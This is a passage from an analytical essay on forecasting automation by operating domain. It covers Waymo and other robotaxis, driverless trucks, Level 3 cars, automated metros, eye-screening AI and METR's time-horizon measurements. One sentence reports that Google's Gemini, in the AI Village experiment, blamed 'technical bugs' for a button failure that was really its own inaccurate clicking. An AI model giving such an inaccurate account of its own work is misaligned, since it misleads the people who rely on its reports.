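Texas required no equivalent of California's two approvals when Waymo opened there. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced the first riders in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio on a single day. But Waymo then took longer to open to everyone in these cities than in San Diego, and in August it still had no freeway service in Dallas. The limits in Texas must therefore have been mainly technical or commercial.

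Contracts also affect how robotaxi services widen. Riders in Austin and Atlanta can book a Waymo only through Uber, and Waymo plans to offer its own app there from January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026). That date depends on Waymo's contract with Uber, so better driving would not have changed it.

Plans for cities where Waymo lacked permission or experience have been less reliable. In late 2025 InsideEVs listed five places where Waymo intended to launch by the end of 2026: Miami, Dallas, Nashville, Washington and London. The first three opened on time, but Washington and London had no public riders in September. When Waymo announced its plan for Washington, it still needed new local rules before it could remove the driver.

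Germany is further behind. In August 2026 Waymo was only about to start mapping streets and testing with specialists at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

### Failures that the written conditions missed

Several of Waymo's worst failures happened in conditions that its ODD appeared to include. The best example is the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. The ODD included city streets and dark traffic lights, but it had no condition covering a large part of the fleet reaching dark lights at once and asking remote staff for confirmation.

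In the explanation Brooks quotes, Waymo said it had introduced these requests as a precaution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time they formed a backlog. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park, partly to keep the cars out of emergency vehicles' way. It then gave the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

A test of one car at one dark traffic light would have missed this problem. The chance of success depended on how many other cars needed help, so the same intersection could be inside the operating domain with 50 cars in the city and outside it with 1,000. Most ODD descriptions omit fleet size.

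By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had already logged more than 50 cases that year of robotaxis getting in its way, for example by stopping in front of fire engines or driving into emergency scenes. An operating domain described as "city streets" includes these situations.

Broad categories also hide weak spots. After the freeway incidents, Waymo said its cars safely passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to SFist (2026). At that rate, they would have made about 380,000 passes between 11 April and 18 May. The recall report describes 13 failures in the same period, or about one in 29,000 passes. But all 13 were on freeways, while the 380,000 includes passes on ordinary streets, so the failure rate on freeways was higher, perhaps much higher. The report also mentions "other events", so 13 is a minimum.

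An update can even remove an ability the cars already had. In autumn 2025, some Waymos that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its lights were still flashing. NHTSA traces the fault to Waymo's August software release, which changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. The cars already had a rule to avoid holding up buses. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting behind a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would drive on. Police issued 12 citations, but there were no collisions, and Waymo replaced the software in November. The service area did not shrink during those two months, but the cars had become less reliable around school buses throughout it.

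### Remote assistance and how often cars need it

When a Waymo can't interpret something it encounters, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent, who looks at its camera images and gives advice. Waymo says its agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle" (The Star, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). A US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a car that has already stopped.

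Whether a remote operator drives the car or only advises it decides whether the service is Level 3 or Level 4. One passenger in the freeway incidents posted a video that, according to SFist, showed a remote operator taking over the car before it drove through the cones. This conflicts with Waymo's description unless the operator was only giving advice, which passengers cannot easily tell apart from remote driving.

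Waymo (2026) reported in February that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time workers. About half of the agents were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, and no other company in a Senate inquiry used staff overseas (Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026)).

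These figures limit how much help the cars can be getting. Seventy agents provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and in that time the fleet drove about four million miles and gave about 400,000 rides:

11,760 hours ÷ 400,000 rides ≈ 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride

This is the maximum, because agents are not busy every minute. A taxi driver spends the whole ride driving, so the labour saved is large even at the maximum.

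The staffing figures are much weaker evidence of how often the cars request help. They would allow each car a request every three miles if requests took 30 seconds and agents were always busy, or every 23 miles if requests took two minutes and agents were busy half the time. Senator Markey's office asked Waymo and six other companies 14 questions about their remote staff, including how often those staff intervene. Without that information, nobody outside the companies can check a forecast that depends on how often the cars request help.

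Average staffing is also a poor measure of how well a service can handle emergencies. If 1,000 cars each needed one minute of attention at once, 70 agents would take more than 14 minutes to answer them all.

The gig workers who close doors that passengers leave open get the jobs through an app called Honk, and Waymo pays them around $20 each time, according to Brooks. Their help does not affect the level, but it adds to the cost of running the service.

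### Cruise's withdrawal

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, was ahead of Waymo for a time. Brooks credits it with the first regular service in a major city's downtown that anyone could use by downloading an app. In June 2022 California let it charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco, but only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or fog. In August 2023 the state allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

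That October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which struck her and dragged her along the road while pulling over. Cruise was not entirely open with regulators about what had happened. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and the company stopped driverless service in all its cities. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it gave up on the robotaxi business in December 2024.

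Cruise's domain went from a whole city at all hours to nothing in less than three months. The software could drive about as well in November as it had in September, but regulators, and then GM, stopped letting it. A forecaster who extrapolated Cruise's growth in the summer of 2023 would have been wrong.

Waymo's growth rate is a biased guide to the industry's because Waymo is the company that survived. One of the two large US services had stopped altogether by the end of 2024, so forecasts of how robotaxis will spread should include the probability that a leading company stops.

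### Tesla, Zoox and Baidu

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, by contrast, works on most roads in the United States, on freeways and in cities, but it is a Level 2 system. Tesla's robotaxi service started in only part of Austin, with an employee in each car. In January 2026 the company began giving some rides there without one.

| | Tesla with a supervising driver | Tesla's robotaxis | Waymo |
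|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Most US roads | Zones in a few cities | Zones in 15 metropolitan areas |
| Person responsible for safety on board | Always | At first, then not on some rides | No |
| How the domain changed | Wide from early on | Small, then growing | Small, then growing |

Tesla's operating domain became much smaller when the company moved from supervised driving at Level 2 to driverless service at Level 4. A system that works across a wide domain at Level 2 may not be reliable enough to do so at Level 4, because a supervised car can be useful even if it makes a serious mistake every few hundred miles, but a driverless car that did so would be unacceptable.

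Tesla's zones have since grown quickly. Lambert compares the 250 square miles Waymo added with Tesla's entire Houston zone, which was about that size in late October 2026. But a service can cover a large area with few cars, as Musk's reduced target of about 60 cars for Austin suggests.

Zoox opened a free robotaxi service in Las Vegas in September 2025. Its vehicles have no steering wheel, and at first they ran between a few fixed stops near the Strip. The rides were free because the federal exemption Zoox held at the time covered demonstrations but not paid rides. By then Waymo was giving roughly 350,000 paid rides a week.

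Baidu is Waymo's closest equivalent in China. In August 2022 it won permission to offer paid driverless rides in two cities, but only in the daytime and within zones of 13 square kilometres in Wuhan and 30 in Chongqing. It later extended the service to much of Wuhan and to other cities. In October 2025 it announced a peak of 250,000 driverless rides in a week, which Waymo had reached six months earlier. The two companies grew to a similar size under very different regulators, which suggests that starting in a small domain and then enlarging it is not specific to the United States.

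### No single order of conditions

A single scale could describe this growth if every service opened its conditions in the same order. They did not.

| Service | Open at the start | Closed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix suburbs, 2020 | Suburban streets at all hours | Downtown, freeways and the airport |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2022 | Dense city streets at night | Daytime, heavy rain and fog |
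| Baidu, Wuhan and Chongqing, 2022 | Small districts by day | Night |
| Zoox, Las Vegas, 2025 | City streets between fixed stops | Free choice of stops |

Cruise started with service only at night and Baidu with service only during the day, so the two companies did not expand in the same order. Both choices made sense, because streets are emptier at night but cameras work better in daylight. Waymo started in suburbs, while Cruise started in a dense city. Zoox began with fixed stops, as Brooks had predicted driverless taxis would, but Waymo skipped that stage.

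The order in which freeway and airport rides arrived varied even within Waymo, so the history of Los Angeles would not have predicted that of San Antonio. Los Angeles had freeway rides before airport rides. San Antonio got airport rides although it had not been one of the four markets with freeway service.

These are records of what companies offered, so they are weaker evidence about what the cars could do. Cruise tested by day long before it could charge for daytime rides, and day and night driving may well have been about equally difficult for its software. But anyone forecasting a service has to predict what will open, including the effects of permits and airport contracts, and the lack of a consistent order makes that harder.

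The stages of access are more regular. In the cities Waymo opened in 2026, employees generally rode first, then invited members of the public, then everyone. When Waymo admitted invited riders in Tampa in September 2026, a forecaster could reasonably have expected the service to open to everyone next, with only the date uncertain. This order is fairly recent. In Phoenix, Waymo carried paying passengers with a safety driver on board and removed the driver later, whereas in Miami and Dallas it removed the driver before carrying any members of the public.

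## Trucks, Level 3 cars, trains and medical devices

Waymo grew by enlarging a small operating domain while its level stayed the same. Driverless trucks, Level 3 cars, driverless metros and software that diagnoses eye disease provide a partial check on whether other technologies spread the same way. These cases were hand-picked and all of them reached customers, so they can't show how common any pattern is.

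### Driverless trucks in Texas

Aurora, Chris Urmson's company, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. The law firm Husch Blackwell dates the launch to 1 May, while other accounts say April. At first one truck made two runs a day, only in daylight, according to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Begins Nighttime Driverless Truck Runs Between Dallas and Houston*. Three months later, three trucks were running day and night.

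The later steps come mainly from Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) and *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The last mileage figure comes from Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026).

| Date | What Aurora added | Driverless miles so far |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Dallas–Houston by day | None |
| July 2025 | Night driving | Over 20,000 |
| October 2025 | Fort Worth to El Paso, 600 miles, westbound only | Over 100,000 |
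| Early 2026 | Rain, fog and heavy wind; the return from El Paso; El Paso–Phoenix in both directions | Over 250,000 |
| July 2026 | New trucks designed to run with nobody on board | 440,000 by June |

The trucks stayed at Level 4 throughout, but within a year Aurora had expanded their domain to more hours, longer distances and more kinds of weather. The weather may have mattered most. Aurora reports that bad weather constrained its driverless runs in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. If the trucks could not run at all during that time, handling all weather would let them run two-thirds more hours on the same roads. The early 2026 release didn't cover all weather, so the real gain was probably smaller, and it would not appear on a map of Aurora's routes.

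Aurora calls these runs "driverless" even though an observer rode in the cab at a partner's request. The observer's presence matters most on the route from Fort Worth to Phoenix, which takes more than 15 hours. Federal rules limit a truck driver to 11 hours at the wheel, so a truck with no one aboard would avoid a long rest stop. But an Aurora spokesperson said that for now the trucks would carry an observer and comply with the limits on working hours, according to Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*.

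The question "When will Aurora open the Phoenix route?" therefore has at least three answers. Husch Blackwell described autonomous hauls on the route in summer 2025, before Aurora had cleared it for driverless runs. Driverless runs with an observer became possible in early 2026. In its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora promised to launch trucks that needed no observer by the end of the second quarter of 2026, and FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported that they launched on 23 July.

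Aurora's monthly driverless mileage did not grow as its operating domain expanded to more routes and weather conditions. Its trucks drove very roughly 45,000 driverless miles a month between October 2025 and January 2026, and about 40,000 a month from then until June. Aurora had ten driverless trucks in December and then reduced the number, partly to free trucks for testing new routes. As with Waymo, the number of vehicles limited how much the service could carry. Aurora's target is more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, and in July the company still expected to put "hundreds" on the road that year (Aurora, 2026).

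Aurora argues that it can now add routes quickly, because American interstate highways resemble each other and software can draw much of the map. It began supervised runs between Dallas and Laredo at almost the same time as it extended its driverless runs to Phoenix, which gives the claim some support. New routes can also depend on permission from the state. Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that in August 2026 Aurora and a rival, Kodiak, received the state's first permits to test such trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

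Kodiak has also chosen Dallas–Houston for its first long-haul driverless service, according to WBAP's *Kodiak Picks Dallas-Houston For Driverless Long-Haul Launch* (2026). In September 2026 the company said its safety case, the structured argument that the trucks are safe enough, was 93% complete and that it planned to launch by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). That percentage measures the paperwork and testing done, and the last 7% could take longer than the rest.

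A forecast of "Level 4 trucks on public highways by the end of 2025" would have come true because of one truck on one road in daylight. A forecast that named the route, hours, weather and people on board would have been far more informative to a haulage company, but it would not have made the start date easier to predict. Paxton calls the industry of the early 2020s a "graveyard" of failed start-ups, while noting that driving along a known highway looks straightforward to automate. Waymo was carrying the public without a driver more than four years before Aurora's first run. Even a narrow domain can be hard. A loaded truck at highway speed, for example, needs a long distance to stop.

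### Level 3 cars

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which let drivers take their eyes off the road, was the first Level 3 system on sale in the United States. It appeared on two luxury sedans in late 2023. In January 2026, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes had temporarily scrapped it.

Drive Pilot had a tiny operating domain. It worked only in California and Nevada and only up to 40 miles per hour, according to WardsAuto. It also needed a mapped highway, daylight, clear weather, readable lane markings and often a vehicle in front, according to a news summary by Particle News. If a 40-minute commute included 10 minutes of slow freeway traffic, Drive Pilot could take over for those 10 minutes on a clear afternoon, but not in rain or after dark.

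Rival systems had similar limits. In 2021, Honda leased 100 Level 3 cars in Japan that could drive themselves in traffic jams at up to 50 kilometres per hour. In 2024, BMW began selling a system in Germany that also worked in the dark, but only at up to 60 kilometres per hour.

Drive Pilot's operating domain did widen a little. Mercedes raised its speed limit in Germany to 95 kilometres per hour (59 miles per hour), but Carscoops reported that the American version stayed at 60 kilometres per hour until regulators approved a higher speed. In June 2025 an update from Mercedes-Benz USA (2025) made the system available in more situations, including certain construction zones.

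Mercedes then moved to a lower level with a much larger domain. It replaced Drive Pilot with a system it calls "Level 2++" (simply Level 2 under J3016), which handles city streets and heavy traffic across the United States while the driver supervises. Particle News puts the price of Drive Pilot at about $2,500 a year and that of the new system, on a smaller car, at $3,950 for three years, or about half as much per year.

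Rising costs, limited usefulness and problems with suppliers had held Level 3 back, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. WardsAuto adds that carmakers must get approval state by state, and that a Level 3 car needs backup systems for steering, braking and power. heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* reports that Mercedes's decision to pause Level 3 caused a media outcry. Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, describes other carmakers also turning to Level 2+ systems that mimic Level 3.

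Level 4 taxis spread to 15 US metropolitan areas while Level 3 cars were introduced and then withdrawn. The most likely reason is that a limited operating domain suits a taxi company better than a private owner. A taxi company can operate only where its cars work and leave other trips to other taxis. A private owner wants to drive to work, to the mountains and home in the rain, and gets little from a system that works on only a small part of those trips. A taxi can also pay for expensive backup parts with fares from many rides a day, whereas a private car is parked most of the time.

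A prediction that Level 3 cars would be on sale in the US by the end of 2023 would have been right, but it would have been wrong to infer that Level 3 would then spread and Level 4 would follow. Forecasting the speeds, states and weather in which drivers could use the system would have given better warning, since the American limits hardly changed for two years and drivers could see how little of their weekly driving fell within them.

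Some evidence still supports the idea of a climb through the levels. Mercedes says it designed the sensors and computer of its Level 2++ system to support Levels 3 and 4 later. It is developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 miles per hour, which would cover ordinary freeway driving, and is testing a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi. New rules could also help, as *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026) reports that China is preparing a mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4. If Mercedes succeeds with the faster system, Level 3 will have returned because its operating domain grew.

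### Driverless metros

Urban railways have their own scale, the grades of automation (GoA). At the lowest grade, GoA 0, the driver drives by sight, as on a tram.

- GoA 1: a driver controls the train, and the signalling system brakes it if it goes too fast or passes a stop signal.
- GoA 2: the train runs between stations by itself, but a driver in the cab starts it, usually works the doors and handles emergencies.
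- GoA 3: nobody sits in the cab, but an attendant travels on the train.
- GoA 4: the train needs no staff on board.

Kobe in Japan opened a fully automated (GoA 4) train line in 1981 and Lille in France followed in 1983, about a decade after Tampa's airport shuttles. Full automation then spread slowly, and in 2018 UITP, the International Association of Public Transport, counted about 1,000 kilometres of fully automated metro, roughly 7% of the world's total.

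Most of that growth came from new lines, because converting an old one is slow and expensive. Paris opened Line 14 as an automated line in 1998. Line 1, which dates from 1900, became fully automatic in 2012, after its operator installed platform doors, new signals and new trains while passengers kept using it. Line 4 followed in early 2024. London's Victoria line has stayed at the same grade since it opened in 1968, with trains that drive themselves between stations and a driver in every cab. The technology for GoA 4 has existed for most of that time, so the delays have more to do with money, disruption, the state of old stations and agreements with staff.

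The scale works well for forecasting a metro because the conditions hardly vary. The trains have their own track, usually in a tunnel or on a viaduct, with no cross traffic. One operator controls the trains, signals and platforms, and can keep people off the rails. The forecast "Line 4 in Paris will reach GoA 4 by the end of 2024" therefore specifies both a grade and a complete operating domain, the line itself. Anyone could check it by seeing whether the trains still had drivers. A forecaster can also add up lines to estimate coverage, such as the share of a city's metro trips taken on automatic trains.

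The grade is much less useful in a forecast that doesn't name a line. "Fully automated metros by 1985" would have been correct, but nobody could have learned from it that most passengers would still ride in trains with drivers for the next 40 years. The grade is also less informative outside metros. Rio Tinto has run iron-ore trains without drivers across the Western Australian desert since about 2018. Like the trains in Lille, they have no staff on board, but they travel hundreds of kilometres in the open and cross roads. Knowing that both systems have the same grade would be little help to a city that wanted to automate its suburban railway.

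Railways did not adopt the grades of automation in order either. Lines in Kobe and Lille opened at GoA 4, and London's Docklands Light Railway opened later, in 1987, at the lower GoA 3.

### AI that diagnoses eye disease

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy. This is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually lead to blindness. According to The Hospitalist, IDx-DR was the first device authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image.

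The FDA's decision, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, reads much like an ODD description. IDx-DR is for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. It looks only for "more than mild" retinopathy, and clinics may use it with only one camera, the Topcon NW400. It does not screen for glaucoma, although people with diabetes may be at higher risk of it. The label in Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* also sets a minimum age of 22 and excludes patients who are pregnant or notice problems with their sight.

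The evidence came from the same narrow setting. IDx, the company that made the software, enrolled 900 patients at 10 primary care sites, where staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training. Among the 819 patients with usable results, the software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4% against a target of 85%. It correctly cleared 89.5% of the others, against a target of 82.5%.

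Other companies followed. The American Academy of Ophthalmology describes EyeArt as the second such system in the United States. Three FDA clearance documents cover the later steps: one from 2023, one for AEYE-DS and one from 2026.

| Date | System | Permitted cameras | Patients (all adults with diabetes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | IDx-DR | Topcon NW400 | No earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |
| 2020 | EyeArt | Two Canon models | No earlier diagnosis of more than mild retinopathy |
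| 2023 | EyeArt | Two Canon models and the Topcon NW400 | No earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |
| 2024 | AEYE-DS | Topcon NW400 and the handheld Optomed Aurora | No earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |
| 2026 | iPredict-DR | iCare DRSPlus | No earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |

In eight years, the list of cameras grew from one to five, though no single system could use all of them. The handheld camera may matter most, because staff can carry it to patients. EyeArt also reports whether the disease threatens the patient's sight, which IDx-DR does not. But the group of patients hardly changed. iPredict-DR's indications in 2026 describe the same people as IDx-DR's in 2018. In 2023, the same document widened EyeArt's domain by adding a camera and narrowed it by excluding people already diagnosed with mild retinopathy.

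The FDA's requirements explain much of the slow pace. An eye doctor can read images from a new camera without a trial, but companies must show how their software's results vary with the camera and with the person using it. EyeArt's maker enrolled 246 people at six sites in a study to add one Topcon model. The software detected 94.4% of diseased eyes with the new camera and 95.9% with a Canon. AEYE-DS was already cleared for use with the NW400 camera, but its maker ran another study for the successor, the NW500, and then sought a further clearance, according to Eyewire.

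The forecast "Autonomous AI will diagnose patients in the United States by 2020" would have been correct, but it would have suggested a much larger change than software cleared for one disease and one camera. A forecast that specified the disease and camera would have been more useful to a clinic, which needs to know whether the software works with the camera it owns. Like a written ODD, a clearance is an imperfect guide to ability, since the software may work with other cameras and patients years before it is cleared for them. A clearance also doesn't show how many clinics bought the software.

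### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hinton's longer deadline passed in autumn 2026, and hospitals are still training radiologists. In 2025, US training programmes offered a record of more than 1,200 posts in diagnostic radiology, and many hospitals could not fill their vacancies. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

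His forecast combined a level of performance, "better than radiologists", with advice about an occupation. It didn't specify which scans or diseases it covered, or whether a doctor would check the result. He was right about one kind of image within about 18 months, when IDx-DR won authorisation to read photographs of the eye, but reading those is not radiologists' work. In radiology, the FDA had cleared hundreds of AI products by 2025. Most look for a particular finding or measure something, and leave the report to a doctor.

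AI can achieve a lot without reducing the number of jobs, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose radiologists spend half their time interpreting images and the rest talking to other doctors, planning scans and carrying out procedures. If software could interpret a tenth of the images without human review, it would save 5% of their time. A hospital with 20 radiologists could then manage with 19, but it would need all 20 again once its workload grew by about 5%.

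Hinton could still be right about the direction. Software that reads most kinds of scan without supervision would save far more than 5%, and the change might come quickly if one system learned many kinds at once. A forecast by domain could have allowed for this by giving separate dates for when software would read, for example, normal chest X-rays, mammograms and brain scans without a doctor's review, and the share of a hospital's work that each represents. That would have suited the people he was advising. Doctors who started specialist training in 2016 needed about five years to finish, so they qualified around his first deadline, when the profession was short of staff.

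## AI performance measured in different kinds of work

Hinton's forecast about radiologists could still come true quickly if one system learned to read many kinds of scan at once. More generally, forecasters don't know whether rapid progress in one kind of work, such as writing software, means that AI will soon improve at other kinds. To find out, they need a unit of performance that applies to very different tasks.

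### The time horizon

The best-known unit is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The two hours measure the difficulty of the task, and the system usually finishes several times faster.

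METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each AI system on every task several times and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task cuts the odds of success by nearly half. A system with a 100-minute horizon would complete 65% of 50-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

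The same system would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 20 minutes, and the curve implies 98% success only on tasks of about one minute. METR (2026) warns that some work is not worth automating below 98%, so people can't necessarily hand over every shorter task to a system with a horizon of several hours.

Tasks of the same length also vary greatly in difficulty for AI. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most real work depends on knowing the people and the project, so METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer.

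### METR's comparison of July 2025

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* examined whether other kinds of work followed the same trend. It compared nine existing benchmarks with METR's own tasks and with data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. METR combined published scores with the best available estimates of how long each task takes a person, and ran almost no new experiments.

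| Kind of work | Test | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| Software and research | METR's own tasks | Timed professionals, for most tasks |
| Fixing real software | SWE-bench Verified | Estimates collected by OpenAI |
| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | A rule of thumb: 8, 20 or 40 minutes, depending on difficulty |
| Contest mathematics | MATH and a mock AIME exam | A METR researcher's own attempts, and a division of the exam's three hours |
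| Advanced science questions | GPQA Diamond | Two experts' times for each question |
| Computer use | OSWorld and WebArena | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Robotics | RLBench | Length of the demonstrations |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME | Length of the video |
| Driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | Distance, converted at 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways |

When METR had scores for individual tasks or levels of difficulty, it estimated both the horizon and the slope. When it had only an overall score, it assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. It also accounted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.

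METR needed a different method for driving. It counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task, and used drivers' reports to estimate the average time between disengagements. If disengagements happen at random and at a constant rate, half of all drives will have had one by 69% of that average time, so METR used that point as the 50% horizon.

The results fell into three groups:

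- Software, mathematics and science had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, sometimes longer, which doubled every two to six months.
- Computer use had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, or a couple of minutes, but they grew at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind.
- Tesla's driving horizon grew by only about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months.

METR found no domain in which time horizons were clearly growing more slowly than exponentially. It expected horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

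These figures are from 2025, and METR called any single benchmark's result "fairly noisy". The assumed slope is one reason. If a system completes 80% of a set of tasks that each take a person 20 minutes, its horizon is about 100 minutes with a slope of 0.6 and 45 minutes with a slope of 1.2. With a slope of 0.25, below which METR considers the horizon meaningless, it would be more than 15 hours. METR was especially uncertain about OSWorld, for which it had to assume the slope.

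Many of the human times were also guesses. The LiveCodeBench times came from one researcher's memory of practising for job interviews. Misjudging all the times by the same factor would change the horizon but not the doubling time, whereas misjudging only the times for long tasks would change both.

On some tests, a horizon was not a meaningful measure of ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give it a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because a question about a long video need not be much harder than one about a short video. The price of a freelance software job was also a poor guide to its difficulty.

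The most serious problem for forecasters is that METR's study included only domains with tasks that researchers could run and score cheaply, which are also the tasks developers can most easily train models on. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, were almost entirely missing. If AI improves more slowly in the unmeasured domains, the similar growth rates in METR's results would make its progress look more even than it is.

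### Whether computer use caught up

METR could not tell whether slow domains would catch up because it had so few of them. Computer use has been the best test of this since then.

In 2025, AI's main weakness in using computers appeared to be a narrow one, inaccurate clicking. OSWorld examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the model had planned the right steps. In an experiment called AI Village, Google's Gemini model attributed an unresponsive "publish" button on its online shop to technical bugs, when it had failed to click the button properly. Inaccurate clicking causes failures on tasks of every length, so better clicking could improve results on all of them at once.

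People complete about 72% of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds. *Where's my ten minute AGI* put the best AI score in 2025 at a little over 40%. By the end of the year, the best score had reached 72.6%, more than the AI Digest forecasters had expected.

AI had therefore caught up with people at computer use on this test, but its time horizon for computer use probably hadn't caught up with its horizon for software. With METR's assumed slope of 0.6, the rise from 40% to 72.6% corresponds to a horizon about five times longer. Software horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026. If both horizons grew at about the same rate, the ratio between them hardly changed.

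OSWorld's tasks are also too short to show whether an agent can work in professional software for an hour. In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* still described operating such software as agents' weakest skill. If computer use stays two years behind, its horizon should reach about 100 minutes in spring 2027, which researchers could check using a test with longer tasks.

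### Software tasks that take a week

AI has kept improving at software work. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast what the longest software horizon would be at the end of the year. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She chose a median of 24 hours and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative.

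*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, which is near the top of Cotra's range. She had named the domain precisely and started from a well-measured trend, but the trend accelerated.

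The horizons are much less certain than their growth rate. METR gave Opus 4.6 a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

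Equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a system needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If tasks in computer use and other domains with short horizons follow the same pattern, horizons in those domains could grow quickly up to 30 minutes and then slow down.

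METR's latest update also included tasks that a computer cannot score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated models on work that matters for AI research. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same generation of models could, however, complete a week of programming.

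### What happens when a forecaster borrows the software trend

Suppose that in July 2025 a forecaster had an invented driver-assistance system with a horizon of 30 minutes and wanted to know when it would reach 50 hours, a hundredfold increase. The time needed is:

Years = log₂(required growth) / doublings per year

A hundredfold increase in the system's horizon, from 30 minutes to 50 hours, takes 6.6 doublings. Software horizons were doubling every four months, so a forecaster who used that rate would expect the increase to take 2.2 years, until about October 2027. At Tesla's rate of 0.6 doublings a year, it would take 11 years, until about August 2036, and the horizon in October 2027 would be about 75 minutes.

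The horizon for computer use was about 50 times shorter than for software but grew at a similar rate. A forecaster who assumed that computer use had already reached the level of software would be too optimistic by 5.6 doublings, or almost two years, whatever the target. The error for driving grows with the target, from about four and a half years for a tenfold increase to almost nine for a hundredfold increase.

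Forecasters need both the current level and the growth rate for each domain, and an error in the growth rate matters more over long periods. They also need to choose the right system. Tesla's trend would have been a poor basis for forecasting driverless taxis, because Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver in several cities in July 2025.

### Freelance projects

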